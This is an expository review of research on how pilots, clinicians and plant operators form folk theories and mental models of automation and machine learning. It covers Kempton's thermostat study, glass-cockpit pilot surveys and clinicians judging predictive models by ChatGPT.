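# How pilots, clinicians, engineers and operators form and revise their beliefs about machine learning

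## Mental models, folk theories and how machine learning works

Pilots, clinicians and industrial plant operators increasingly work with machine learning, in which a computer program derives its behaviour from examples. Few of them have examined how such a system works internally, but they still have to decide, often many times a shift, whether to act on its output. To do so, they rely on some idea of how it works, which they pick up from colleagues, older equipment, consumer products such as ChatGPT and their own use. Much of the research on such ideas concerns conventional automation, such as autopilots and rule-based hospital alerts, which follows rules written by engineers.

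### Mental models and folk theories

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which the person uses to predict and explain what it does. Psychologists and control engineers had used the term for years, but Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, found few explicit definitions. They proposed defining a mental model by its function, as whatever allows a person to describe a system's purpose and form, explain its workings and current state, and predict its future states. They conceded that this definition barely separates a mental model from knowledge in general.

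Mental models usually contain errors. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman argued that they must be functional but need not be technically accurate. For example, he watched experienced pocket calculator users press the clear button several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. The habit, which some called a superstition, took almost no effort and gave them one rule that worked on every calculator they owned.

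A folk theory is an informal, often partly tacit explanation of how a technology works, which guides how people act toward it. Unlike a mental model, which belongs to one person, a folk theory is usually shared. The related term "cultural schema" refers to a pattern of belief shared within a profession, which members can use before they have any experience of their own.

### Two theories of a thermostat

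*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) is the standard demonstration that a folk theory changes what people do. Kempton interviewed Michigan householders about their thermostats, which are conventional automation with a single dial, and found two theories of how they work. None of the evidence concerns machine learning or people at work.

In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer but doesn't heat the room any faster. In the valve theory, the dial controls the flow of heat, as a tap controls water. Someone who comes home cold and holds the valve theory will turn the dial well past the temperature they want and turn it back later, while someone who holds the feedback theory will set the temperature they want and wait. Bill, an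 informant in his thirties who was well educated, compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. He told Kempton that he was ignorant about how thermostats work, then described a complete theory and matching rules for operating one.

Kempton compared the interviews with hourly records of thermostat settings from 26 houses in New Jersey. In one house, the setting changed when people would be waking, leaving or coming home. In another, it changed nearly every hour that anyone was awake, as he would expect if people were balancing a flow by hand. This link is suggestive at best, since he had interviewed neither household, and he noted that a domestic quarrel over the temperature could produce the same record. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* shows another limit of such records. In 47 flats followed for 12 months, about a quarter of the households hardly touched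 the controls, so their settings would reveal little about how they thought the heating worked.

Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. The figure rests on small samples. Of the 12 informants he interviewed closely, two gave the theory in full and at least three more gave part of it. In a study of 38 Welsh houses, 62% of respondents thought a higher setting would heat a cold house faster. Between 24% and 46% of 43 college students would have turned the dial up for that reason.

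Engineers regard the valve theory of the thermostat as false, but it leads to several correct actions. People who hold it turn the heat up in cold weather, which is right in many houses because draughts chill the outlying rooms. When they come in from the cold, they set the dial higher than the temperature they want, and they do feel warm sooner because walls and clothing warm more slowly than the air. They also expect a lower setting at night to save fuel, and it does. One informant's husband held the correct feedback theory but had no theory of how a house loses heat, and he wrongly concluded that reheating the house would cancel the saving. The valve theory's main drawbacks are needless adjustments and the fuel wasted when somebody forgets to turn the dial back down.

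It was also hard to change. During the interview, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace switched itself on at night. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten this theory and had probably gone back to his old habits.

### Why experts have folk theories too

Researchers have disagreed about who can hold a folk theory. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) lists four definitions used in human-computer interaction research, one of which limits folk theories to non-professionals. Read strictly, that definition would exclude the engineers who build a system, even when they describe it loosely.

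*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) takes the wider view, which is more useful for studying skilled workers. For Lin, "folk" describes a kind of explanation, however sophisticated the speaker, and one researcher can hold an informal account alongside a technical one. For example, academics coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" as shorthand for a broad critique of large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems trained on text that are behind products like ChatGPT. The critique covered the scale of LLMs, the sources of their data and the harms of synthetic text. The phrase became a folk theory when people took it out of that argument and used it as a complete account of what LLMs are.

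Experiments outside computing support the idea that training leaves the older theory in place. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* cites work in which expert biologists under time pressure fell back on an intuitive biology where plants are not alive, and in which physical scientists endorsed the statement that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Those experts could easily have given the scientific answer if asked for it directly. The results show that an advanced degree doesn't always prevent such errors, but not whether physicians or pilots under pressure make similar ones about AI.

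Lin sorts common beliefs about LLMs into six misconceptions, each with something right in it.

| Belief | What is right in it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An LLM is just autocomplete | Its initial training consists of predicting the next piece of text | Further training and added tools change what the finished product can do |
| An LLM gives the average of the internet | It learns statistical patterns from a vast body of text | It learns a wide range of possible continuations, and prompts and settings affect which ones appear |
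| An LLM copies its training data | Some passages do come out word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| A chatbot remembers everything about its user, or nothing | The model itself stays fixed during use | The product may store conversations elsewhere and feed them back in |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | The training alters the same numbers that encode the model's skills |
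| An LLM thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is no proof of beliefs or intentions, and the lack of a human-like mind does not make the skill trivial |

Lin argues from examples and offers no new data on how many people hold each belief. Some of the examples are harsh. For instance, Lin finds the autocomplete misconception in a warning from the Association for Psychological Science that LLMs can produce text that is plausible as language but not as science, but the warning is true.

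The practical advice to judge the whole product in its setting, and not the model alone, is sounder. Lin cites a 2024 randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, then a leading LLM, scored only 2 percentage points above a control group on diagnostic reasoning, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 working alone beat the same control group by 16 points, so its performance alone was a poor guide to how much it would help physicians. In a follow-up trial, the clinician and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis. Clinicians reached 82% to 85% accuracy, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

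### Basic facts about machine learning

Judging whether a belief about AI is accurate takes a handful of facts, beginning with the kinds of system that professionals meet.

Conventional automation follows written rules. One example is an autopilot holding an altitude. Another is Mycin, an early medical program that *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) classes as rule-based, separate from the machine-learning systems that are its main subject. Rules can still combine in ways that surprise a pilot. Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for cases in which working automation does something its operator did not expect, but an engineer can usually trace the event to particular rules.

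A predictive model is a machine-learning system trained for one task, such as estimating a ward patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A training procedure fits the model to past cases, so nobody writes its rules by hand. An LLM is also trained, but it can be used for a far wider range of tasks. A doctor can ask the same LLM to draft a discharge letter and to suggest diagnoses, and it will produce fluent text for both, even if nobody has tested it on either task.

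Training and use are separate stages. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a set of examples. A sepsis model might get its weights from records of several years of past admissions. On the ward, it applies those weights to each patient without changing them.

Many models stay fixed after deployment until someone updates them, largely because a test result holds only for the version that was tested. When a nurse dismisses a false sepsis alert, the hospital may log the dismissal, but the next patient's score comes from the same weights. Developers can build systems that keep learning in use, so it is worth checking whether a particular product does.

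An LLM's weights also stay fixed in ordinary use, although conversation makes this hard to notice. If a doctor corrects a chatbot, the correction becomes part of the text that the model processes for its next reply. A quiz in *PatchLens* (2026), a project on explaining the insides of AI models to non-experts, includes the point that examples in a prompt are input and do not retrain the model for anyone.

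A typical predictive model gives the same score whenever it receives the same vital signs and laboratory results. An LLM, however, computes probabilities for the possible next pieces of text, and the product then picks one, often partly at random, so two doctors who type the same question can get different answers. Lin explains that developers can reduce this variation by changing the settings.

If a sepsis model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies, about 20 of every 100 patients who score 20% will develop sepsis. The scores of the other 80 were not mistakes, because a risk score describes a group of patients. It does not measure how ill a patient is, and some products issue scores that only rank patients and are not probabilities. When an LLM writes that it is "99% sure", that figure is generated text like the rest of its answer, and it may not match how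 often such answers are right.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. A camera system trained to find runways on pictures taken in clear daylight may do badly over snow. It can still display the usual runway outline, with no on-screen warning that the conditions differ from those in its training pictures.

### Three standards of accuracy

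A folk theory can describe the mechanism correctly, predict behaviour well, or be good enough to act on safely. It can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. LLMs do generate text piece by piece, but people whose theory ends there tend to underrate a product that adds search and other tools. The valve theory of thermostats gets the mechanism wrong but predicts much of what happens in a house.

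Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, measured how closely people's predictions matched what algorithms actually did. The 1,250 participants were Americans recruited online, not professionals, and the algorithms were 25 ways of ranking social media posts. Some counted likes, and others used machine learning, including one in which an LLM rated the quality of the writing. Each participant studied a feed ranked in one of these ways, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts would rank higher.

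Participants averaged 85% accuracy when the ranking followed an idea that came readily to mind, formed a single concept and matched their own judgement of that concept. When any of those conditions failed, they averaged 54%, where guessing would have given 50%. Technical complexity was not the obstacle, since people predicted the LLM's ratings of writing quality well but did little better than chance on a simple count of first-person pronouns.

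Participants whose theory fully matched the algorithm were right 97.5% of the time. Completely wrong theories averaged only 55%, but 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the algorithm. One woman scored 87% by putting the post with fewer words on top, although her feed used a formula of likes, retweets and views. Wrong theories can work like this because features are often correlated. Among the posts that tested the likes ranking, retweets gave the same order every time, so a participant who believed the feed ranked posts by retweets could not have discovered the error.

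A false theory of this sort lasts as long as the correlation behind it. In ordinary conditions, the person who holds it keeps seeing it confirmed and has no reason to look further. When conditions change, the theory can fail at the same time as the model, when a professional most needs it to be right.

So predicting well under ordinary conditions is not enough for safety. Popowski and colleagues caution that spotting an algorithm's errors often takes some knowledge of its internals, which their task did not test. Similarly, ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* widens the definition of a mental model from how a system works to include how it fails and what the workarounds are. The change followed a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators, who supervise complex industrial systems. The sample is small, but the broader definition is hard to dispute.

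Whether a false belief is safe depends on how much harm a mistake can do. Norman's calculator users had false beliefs that were safe because an extra button press harms nobody. In a hospital, false beliefs about a system can lead to over-reliance (also called automation bias), which means following the system's output when it is wrong, or to under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right.

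Suppose a nurse believes that a sepsis model reads the whole chart, as a doctor would, when it uses only vital signs and laboratory results. On most shifts this belief does no harm, because patients who look septic in the notes usually have abnormal results too. But if a patient's only early sign is a remark in the admission note, the score stays low, and it reassures the nurse, who thinks the model has taken the remark into account. Months of ordinary use might never have exposed the mistake, but one sentence listing the model's inputs could have done so during onboarding (the instruction or practice that someone gets before starting work with a particular AI system).

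## Beliefs a profession passes on before anyone has used the system

Professionals often have a detailed theory of a system before they first use it. The best evidence comes from airline pilots in the 1990s and concerns conventional automation. New airliners then had flight management computers that could guide the aircraft from shortly after take-off until after landing. Pilots chose among many modes, each giving the computer a different job, and the system sometimes changed modes by itself.

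### Survey answers that barely changed in ten years

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews who flew the Boeing 757 at two US airlines. A "glass cockpit" has computer-driven screens in place of many of the dials. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage a flight. They also marked how far they agreed with a list of statements about automation.

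For *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (1999), Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed pilots of the 757 and the closely related 767 at a different airline in 1998. The pilots responded to 15 of Wiener's 36 statements and one new one. They had a median of 2,570 hours in the aircraft, compared with 1,100 in Wiener's study, but their answers were very similar. Answers to some statements clustered around one point of the five-point scale, while other statements split the pilots into two camps. The statements that had divided Wiener's pilots mostly divided these pilots too.

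More than twice the experience should have changed pilots' attitudes more if those attitudes came only from their own flying. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a later paper by Edwin Hutchins and colleagues, proposes that the pilots' answers came partly from the cultural schemas of their profession. The available text is an unfinished draft that still contains the authors' notes to themselves.

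### What pilots expected of the Airbus A320

The draft reports interviews at another US airline with pilots who had begun training for the A320, a highly automated airliner, but had not yet flown it. Several had flown other automated aircraft, while the rest came from older types such as the DC-8. The researchers asked open questions about the pilots' careers and expectations, then searched the transcripts for recurring lines of reasoning. Pilots with and without experience of automation raised the same kinds of concern. The draft does not give the number of pilots interviewed or how often each concern came up.

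Most of what the pilots said fitted a three-step schema in which properties of the automation lead to a kind of experience, which then has consequences for the pilot. For example, "it does everything", so "you don't do anything", which "makes flying easier". The consequences could also be negative. Because the aircraft is "so automated", the pilot is "not flying, just monitoring", and "skills erode". Pilots also applied the schema in reverse to older aircraft, which they thought kept them "more involved" and therefore more aware of what was happening.

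The researchers called another pattern the "spoiled" schema. A normal life teaches people to cope, but an easy life erodes that ability and makes it hard to go back. In the pilots' version, conventional aircraft build flying skills and the Airbus takes them away ("it makes you lazy"), so anyone who later returns to an older cockpit will struggle because "you become addicted to the information". The general schema isn't about aircraft, so a pilot could find it convincing without knowing anything about the A320.

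The trainees could also explain automation surprises. Some expected modes to "pop up" and be hard to tell apart, leaving a pilot wondering why the aircraft was not descending. Others expected correct procedures to prevent this. Some worried about who would be in charge, and one cited a fatal crash at Roselawn, Indiana. In his account, the computer had prevented the crew from extending the flaps again. That aircraft was an ATR, a different type from the one he was about to fly.

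### Predicting the shape of the answers

*Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* then used these schemas to explain the 1998 survey. It proposed that each statement brings one or more schemas to mind. If the schemas all favor the same answer, most pilots should answer similarly, and a chart of the answers will have one peak. If the schemas conflict and different pilots follow different ones, the chart will have two peaks. The researchers made predictions for ten of the 16 statements and left out the other six because they considered the interviews too remote from them.

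| Statement | What the schemas suggest | Peaks predicted | Peaks found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I worry about losing my flying skills | Unused skills decay, but pilots are proud of theirs and many fly by hand to keep them | Two | Two (slight) |
| I always know which mode is on | Training demands it, but modes are complex | Two | Two (slight) |
| I use automation mainly because my company wants me to | This offends pilots' sense of autonomy | One | One |
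| Automation frees me to manage the flight | It removes routine work, but involvement may improve awareness | Two (slight) | One |
| Automation still surprises me | Surprises are a recognised hazard, but admitting to them is awkward | Two (slight) | Two (slight) |
| Automation keeps me ahead of the aircraft | It "does everything" | One | One |
| Automation doesn't reduce workload | Monitoring is work, but flying is easier | Two | Two |
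| I use automation mainly because it helps me do the job | That is what it is for | One | One |
| I sometimes feel like a button pusher | Pilots dislike the idea, but buttons are much of the job | Two | Two |
| There are still modes I don't understand | The system is complex, but pilots see themselves as competent | Two | Two |

Nine of the ten predictions matched the answers on the 562 usable surveys, which came from pilots who averaged 11,833 flying hours. About four in five pilots who were sent the survey did not return it.

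Luck is unlikely to explain this result, since tossing a coin for each statement would get nine or more right only about once in 100 attempts. Hindsight is a bigger problem, because the researchers had already published the shapes of the answers when they made their "predictions". They also had no numerical rule for what counted as a second peak, and they scored themselves generously. They expected opinion to spread on an eleventh statement, about making fewer errors in automated aircraft, but the answers formed a single peak at "neutral". They marked this as both a hit and a miss and left it out of the count.

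In the theory, conflicting schemas can divide a profession into two camps, or they can leave each pilot undecided, which produces many neutral answers. According to the draft, the schemas alone probably aren't enough to predict which will happen. The researchers also drew on other knowledge for several predictions, such as the airline's recent decision to let pilots choose how much automation to use.

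A simpler explanation for some of the stability is that both surveys covered pilots of the 757 family, so both groups could have learned the same lessons from the same cockpit. Hutchins and colleagues also reported that responses to the "button pusher" statement had one peak in Wiener's survey and two in theirs, which is hard to reconcile with an unchanging belief. They found that pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises and fewer modes they did not understand, so the answers did partly reflect experience. In the draft, they accept that a survey measures some unknown mixture of experience and shared belief, and advise anyone who wants to know what pilots do to watch them fly.

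The interviews are better evidence for cultural schemas than the nine correct predictions, because trainees who had never flown an automated aircraft could not have been reporting their own experience of one.

A larger study, *Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999), supports the A320 interviews. It surveyed 147 Continental Airlines pilots on the first day of their 757 training. About 40 had flown a glass cockpit before, and their answers differed from the others' on only three of 20 statements. One difference was that they worried less about the equipment's reliability. A group of 40 is too small to reveal modest differences, but the study at least gives numbers for a comparison that the interviews left vague.

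Three to four months later, 102 of the pilots answered again, and they agreed significantly less than on the first day with eight of the 20 statements. These included both the worry that automation would erode their skills and the claim that it makes flying safer. Over roughly the next year, only three of 24 answers changed.

### How the pilots' expectations held up

The "spoiled" schema was partly right. Returning to an older cockpit was difficult, as the trainees expected, but the difficulty seems to have passed quickly. Drawing mainly on what pilots had said in earlier interviews and surveys, Wiener and colleagues concluded that those who went back had trouble at first but regained their former proficiency within a trip or two. They most missed the moving map. Without it, they found it hard to keep track of their position when air traffic control turned them off a published route near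 an airport. Wiener and colleagues knew of no research that had studied the return directly.

The belief that skills erode has lasted much longer. *Flying Glass* (2009), a study of pilots' perceptions after 20 years of automated flight decks, found that pilots were positive overall but still worried about losing manual skills. Gillen (2010) reported a more direct test in *Diminishing Skills?*, an article in the magazine AeroSafety World. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot, although they believed they had retained their skills. This result fits the belief, but without a record of how well the same pilots flew before, it cannot show that automation eroded their skills.

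Pilots also act on this belief, which makes it harder to test. Wiener found that 90% of the Boeing 757 pilots who answered his questionnaire tried to fly part of every trip by hand. If hand-flying preserves skill, pilots who fear losing a skill may keep it because that fear makes them practice, and the fear will then look unfounded.

### From autopilots to AI

Pilots have since applied their beliefs about conventional automation to AI. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots about future AI assistants of any kind. Three were test pilots with fighter backgrounds, and the fourth had flown for an airline. One had first-hand experience with a research prototype and said that he would have thrown a co-pilot like that off his flight deck.

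Mostly, though, they reasoned from the automation they knew. One said "flight automation is a dream" when everything goes as planned, but it sometimes can't keep up when plans change. The group expected the same of AI. They thought it could help diagnose faults or suggest options, but would become a burden in situations beyond its abilities, because the crew would have to dismiss unsuitable alerts or type in missing information. They also insisted that the pilot must have the final say, much as some of the A320 trainees had about 20 years earlier. None of the four had been through a highly critical incident, so they had presumably learned about the worst cases from training, accident reports or colleagues.

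Their picture of AI also came from their experience of working with people. They imagined AI as a single artificial colleague ("the AI human, so to speak") and judged it by the standards of a good co-pilot, who thinks ahead and understands what the captain intends. Those standards are reasonable for a system sold as a co-pilot, but less useful for judging a predictive model that only finds runways in camera images.

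Some of what pilots know about conventional automation applies to machine learning. They expect a system to fail when conditions get complicated, which is a sensible starting point for thinking about distribution shift. But their usual way of noticing a failure may not work for machine learning. One pilot said he never interprets the exact hydraulic pressure and only checks that the reading is in the green range. That works because engineers know the normal pressure and can mark it on the display. Zhang and colleagues warn that a complex AI model could leave pilots without clear expectations to check its output against. None of the reservations they report concerns the model's training data, which a pilot would need to know about to guess which conditions might make the model fail.

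Zhang and colleagues were confident that a larger sample would have given similar results, because all four pilots shared the main concern. Other pilots might agree, but if the concern is part of a cultural schema, they would do so whether or not it was true of AI. Four interviews are also too few to show how common the concern is, which would take a larger study such as the European survey of aviation professionals.

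### Stories about medical AI

For *The “Magical Theory” of AI in Medicine* (2024), Lorenzini and colleagues interviewed 41 people in senior positions who worked with medical AI. The interviews took place between November 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and concentrated on clinical decision support and wearable devices, so they provide little evidence about attitudes to LLMs. The team analysed the 30 interviews that contained stories about AI. Only nine of those 30 people had a medical background, and most of the others were ethicists, lawyers or computer scientists. The team found its first participants through publications and company affiliations, so the sample is a poor guide to what ordinary clinicians believe.

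Some participants described AI as a competitor that outperforms doctors, but most described it as an assistant. A few had only praise, including a computer scientist who called it "the Holy Grail" and a lawyer who could see no negative effects. Many more complained about hype. The phrase in the article's title comes from a bioethicist, who said that a lot of physicians have a "magical theory of machine learning" in which they throw numbers into a hopper and results come out. A participant with a medical background said that ignorant people think deep learning is magic. Both were describing what other people believe, so the study is better evidence of how people who work on medical AI see physicians than of what physicians themselves believe.

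The 1998 pilot survey came closer to recording such a belief first-hand. Hutchins and colleagues noticed that some pilots felt automation kept them ahead of the aircraft but also reported surprises and modes they did not understand. They labelled this pattern "magic", a word pilots had used for the automation in interviews. It was more common among pilots with fewer hours in automated aircraft, so pilots may outgrow the idea, although a survey taken at one point in time can't show any individual doing so.

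Lorenzini and colleagues sorted the interviews using a list of stories about AI they had drawn from earlier literature. This made it easy to find familiar stories and harder to notice new ones. They had also already argued in print that AI should assist physicians, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced how they presented the results.

### Real experience or repetition

A shared belief is more likely to come from experience if it includes details that someone could only have learned by using the system. The pilots who went back to older cockpits could name the display they missed and the situation in which they missed it. The belief that "skills erode" is much vaguer because it leaves out which skills and how quickly. Gillen's test was useful because it checked that general worry by measuring how well pilots flew five specific manoeuvres.

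The number of people who hold a belief is a much weaker guide. If 100 pilots have heard about Roselawn, they still have only one accident to learn from, and each retelling may have changed the details. Similarly, several participants in the medical interviews, including a psychologist and a computer scientist, described AI as outstanding at reading medical images. They may have been right, but they were probably repeating published results or other people's accounts, so their agreement adds little to the original evidence.

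Other shared beliefs are hopes or values that people have not yet been able to test against experience. Some interviewees hoped that AI would give doctors more time with each patient. Lorenzini and colleagues point out that hospitals could use the time to see more patients instead. Nearly everyone agreed that AI would not and could not replace clinicians, and the article suggests that this may have become a belief people accept without further justification.

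Written sources can pass on mistakes in the same way. The article's introduction describes machine learning as AI that "continuously" learns from the data it is fed, which is wrong for the many models that stop learning once they are in use.

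## Judging clinical and cockpit AI by ChatGPT and other familiar products

Professionals also judge new systems by products they know from outside work. A doctor who has never seen a predictive model has probably tried ChatGPT, and can use that experience to guess how the model will behave. The householder who compared his thermostat to a gas pedal reasoned the same way.

### How the comparison works

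People who reason by analogy start from something familiar, which psychologists call the source. They match some of its features to those of a new system, then predict that the two will be alike in other ways. The prediction tends to be right if both systems have whatever causes the predicted feature. It often fails if they look alike but work differently, a common problem with AI because the label covers so many kinds of system.

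A family doctor might ask ChatGPT for evidence on a treatment and get a reference to an article that doesn't exist. If her clinic later installs a model that predicts how long patients with a serious illness will live, she may expect it to have ChatGPT's faults because, like ChatGPT, it is labelled "AI", takes in information about a patient and answers within seconds without showing how it reached the answer.

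| What she expects from ChatGPT | Does it hold for the survival model? |
| --- | --- |
| It can be wrong without showing any doubt | Yes. A bare estimate of "14 weeks" looks the same for a typical patient as for one unlike anybody in the training data |
| Its answers depend on its training data | Yes. A model that learned from hospital patients may do badly in a family practice |
| Its information may be out of date | Yes. The training records may predate a treatment that now prolongs life |
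| It may invent a reference | No. It produces an estimate and writes no text |
| It may answer the same question differently next time | Not usually. The same patient data give the same estimate |
| Using it sends patient details to an outside company | It depends on where the clinic runs the model |

A clinician's memory of ChatGPT inventing a reference is a poor guide to a model that makes forecasts about patients. The model's output will contain no made-up text, so checking for it may reassure her too soon. She may also ignore a useful forecast because she assumes the computer made it up. She would learn more by checking whether the patient's data are complete and whether the model's developers tested it on similar people.

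*Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* describes two studies that illustrate the contrast. In one, ChatGPT-4 proposed treatments for 20 cancer cases. It produced more recommendations than a panel of human specialists and worked faster, but its answers were only moderately consistent across repeated runs. In the other, researchers built a model to estimate the risk of colorectal cancer returning within five years of surgery. Given one patient whose cancer returned and one whose cancer did not, the model would assign the higher risk to the first about five times in six. It also showed which clinical variables had contributed to each patient's score. Its mistakes would be risk estimates that were too high or too low, which a doctor could not spot by looking up a reference.

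### What clinicians have in mind when they talk about AI

The most direct evidence that doctors compare predictive models with ChatGPT comes from Canada. Between November 2023 and May 2024, Postill, Dent and colleagues interviewed 18 residents training to be family physicians, and they interviewed four of them again in August 2024 (*Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, 2025). The interviewers described an imaginary tool that could accurately predict how many weeks a patient had left to live. The residents often assumed that all AI was "like ChatGPT" and commonly confused systems that generate content with systems that forecast outcomes.

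The article doesn't give the number of residents who made this assumption. The residents also had little else to compare the tool with, since Canadian primary care had no general survival model of this kind. Even so, they raised some objections that apply well to a predictive model, including that a patient might be an exception to the trends in the training data. Some compared the tool to the risk calculators doctors already use, which resemble it much more than ChatGPT does.

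Other residents expected too much. One thought the tool would let the doctor, patient and family all accept that "this is the week it's going to happen". The interviewers had encouraged this by describing the tool as accurate, so the remark may reflect the wording of the question more than the resident's view of AI.

Pruski, Rollings and Withers (2026), in *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, noticed a similar tendency in four focus groups held between June and September 2025. Only six of the 21 participants were practising healthcare professionals. The others were members of the public, sixth-form students and retirees. Although each session opened with a machine-learning example, participants still seemed to think mainly of LLMs and did not always distinguish them from other machine learning.

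The facilitators formed this impression from all four groups, so it doesn't show how far the professionals shared the tendency. The professionals gave some examples that sound like uses of chatbots. One worried about putting confidential patient information into AI tools and suggested that AI could write a patient's meal plan in seconds. Five of the six used AI every week in their personal lives. The facilitators also let people discuss AI in general, so some may have talked about LLMs because they cared about them rather than because they thought all AI worked like LLMs.

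The retirees were the most aware that the discussion was meant to be about machine learning, although they seemed to have less experience of AI than the students. One possible explanation is that a familiar product draws people's attention away from other kinds of AI. But there were only four retirees, and three had worked in healthcare.

The third piece of evidence is a 2025 survey by Linardon and colleagues of clinicians who treat eating disorders and of people with symptoms of one. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence* (Burger and Ghosh, 2025) reports that 59% of the clinicians and 18% of the patients had used AI, mainly LLMs such as ChatGPT. *Artificial intelligence in eating disorder research* adds that the clinicians most commonly used ChatGPT for administrative tasks.

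The survey figures cover what people had used, not what they believed AI to be. They therefore don't establish what Burger and Ghosh conclude, which is that both groups took LLMs to be the whole of AI and that the survey's definition of AI did little to correct them. A clinician who has used only ChatGPT can still know that a relapse-prediction model works differently.

The commentary is more convincing about how hard such surveys are to interpret. Only 28% of the clinicians disagreed that AI can improve accuracy, for example, but some may have been thinking of a chatbot and others of a predictive model. Any survey about "AI" that doesn't specify which kind has the same problem.

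Experts in this exchange also argued from the AI they knew best. In *Perceived Barriers and Facilitators of Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Sharp called the survey preliminary and argued from experience building chatbots that careful design with patients and clinicians could overcome their concerns. Burger and Ghosh, who had reviewed machine learning for eating disorders, argued that predictive models were better suited to clinical decisions. They cited a 2024 comparison in which predictive models did better than LLMs, but LLMs have since become much stronger.

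Clinicians might be less likely to judge clinical AI by ChatGPT if they had more experience with other AI. In *AI for mental health*, a survey of 45 mental health clinicians, 44.4% had no formal knowledge of AI and another third had only minimal familiarity with it. None of the eight clinicians interviewed had used AI tools.

People who have access to a predictive model can experiment with it. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) analysed 2024 interviews with eight Dutch clinicians, five of whom had professional experience with prediction models. Some learned how a system behaved by changing what they entered. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the predicted response to treatment would change. Because such a model does not vary its answers at random, any change must come from the new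 age. A doctor who expected the answers to vary as ChatGPT's do might not think of trying this. But the experiment can't establish that a fit 80-year-old will respond like a 70-year-old.

### Evidence from aviation and other industries

There is much less evidence about consumer products and cockpit AI. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a European Union Aviation Safety Agency survey that closed in January 2024. In it, 231 aviation professionals rated eight hypothetical uses of AI, and those who found a use unacceptable could explain why.

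Responding to a system that could abandon a landing by itself, at least one person gave the autopilot as an example of AI. Another respondent, worried about controllers losing their skills, compared AI to the motor on an electric bicycle, which is good for riders unless it replaces the exercise. This comparison uses a consumer product, but it is about how help affects people's abilities, not how AI works.

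A third scenario involved AI that listened for misunderstandings between pilots and air traffic controllers. None of the eight comments printed with that scenario mentions a phone's voice assistant, though it would have been an obvious comparison, especially since the imaginary system misheard some accents more often than others. But the survey asked for objections, not comparisons, so people may have had voice assistants in mind without writing about them.

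Timing may explain why ChatGPT is not more prominent in some aviation research. *Virtual flight deck crew assistance utilizing artificial intelligence methods to interpret NOTAMs* (Dieter, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten pilots about using AI to sort the notices that warn crews of closed runways and other hazards. The journal received the manuscript in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the pilots probably had little or no chance to use it before they were interviewed. They often spoke of "the AI" as if it were one thing. The researchers had also used the term for every method in the field, to keep the conversation simple.

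The clearest comparison with cars comes from an AIN opinion column, *If You Believe the Hype, We Should All Be Looking for Work* (2024). The columnist, a crew member on large long-range aircraft, had read an article by the engineer Missy Cummings about what self-driving cars can teach people about AI. The columnist already believed that humans should remain central in the cockpit, and the article left them "persuaded even more." One column can't show how many pilots reason this way.

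The trade press can also lead readers to apply ideas about LLMs to other AI systems. African Pilot (2026) covered *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a position paper by the European and international pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA, and warned that AI systems may produce plausible but incorrect outputs, which it called "hallucination". That word is now closely associated with chatbots, and it fits some kinds of cockpit AI better than others. A predictive model that finds runways in camera images might outline one that isn't there, but it can't write a false explanation for the error.

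Air traffic controllers already use tools at work that are closer to a new AI system than consumer products such as ChatGPT are. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) found that UK controllers learned when to trust their existing tools from daily use and from colleagues' experiences. This finding does not establish whether they would judge a new AI system by those tools or by a product they use at home.

None of these studies shows pilots or controllers judging AI at work by comparing it to driver assistance, satellite navigation or voice assistants, and none examines how plant operators or serving military personnel make such comparisons. Researchers could investigate this fairly easily by describing a new system to people in these jobs and asking what it reminds them of.

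### The weight of one memorable case

One invented reference proves that an LLM can invent references, but it is very little evidence of how often that happens. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A false reference is surprising, so it is easier to remember than hundreds of correct answers. It also makes a good story, which colleagues may pass on, as a trainee pilot did with the Roselawn crash.

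Successes can be just as memorable. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, an acute-care clinician recalled that an AI program had caught a small bleed around the brain that a radiologist had missed, and said, "It was really cool to see that." This one case shows that the program can help, but not whether it helps often enough to outweigh its mistakes.

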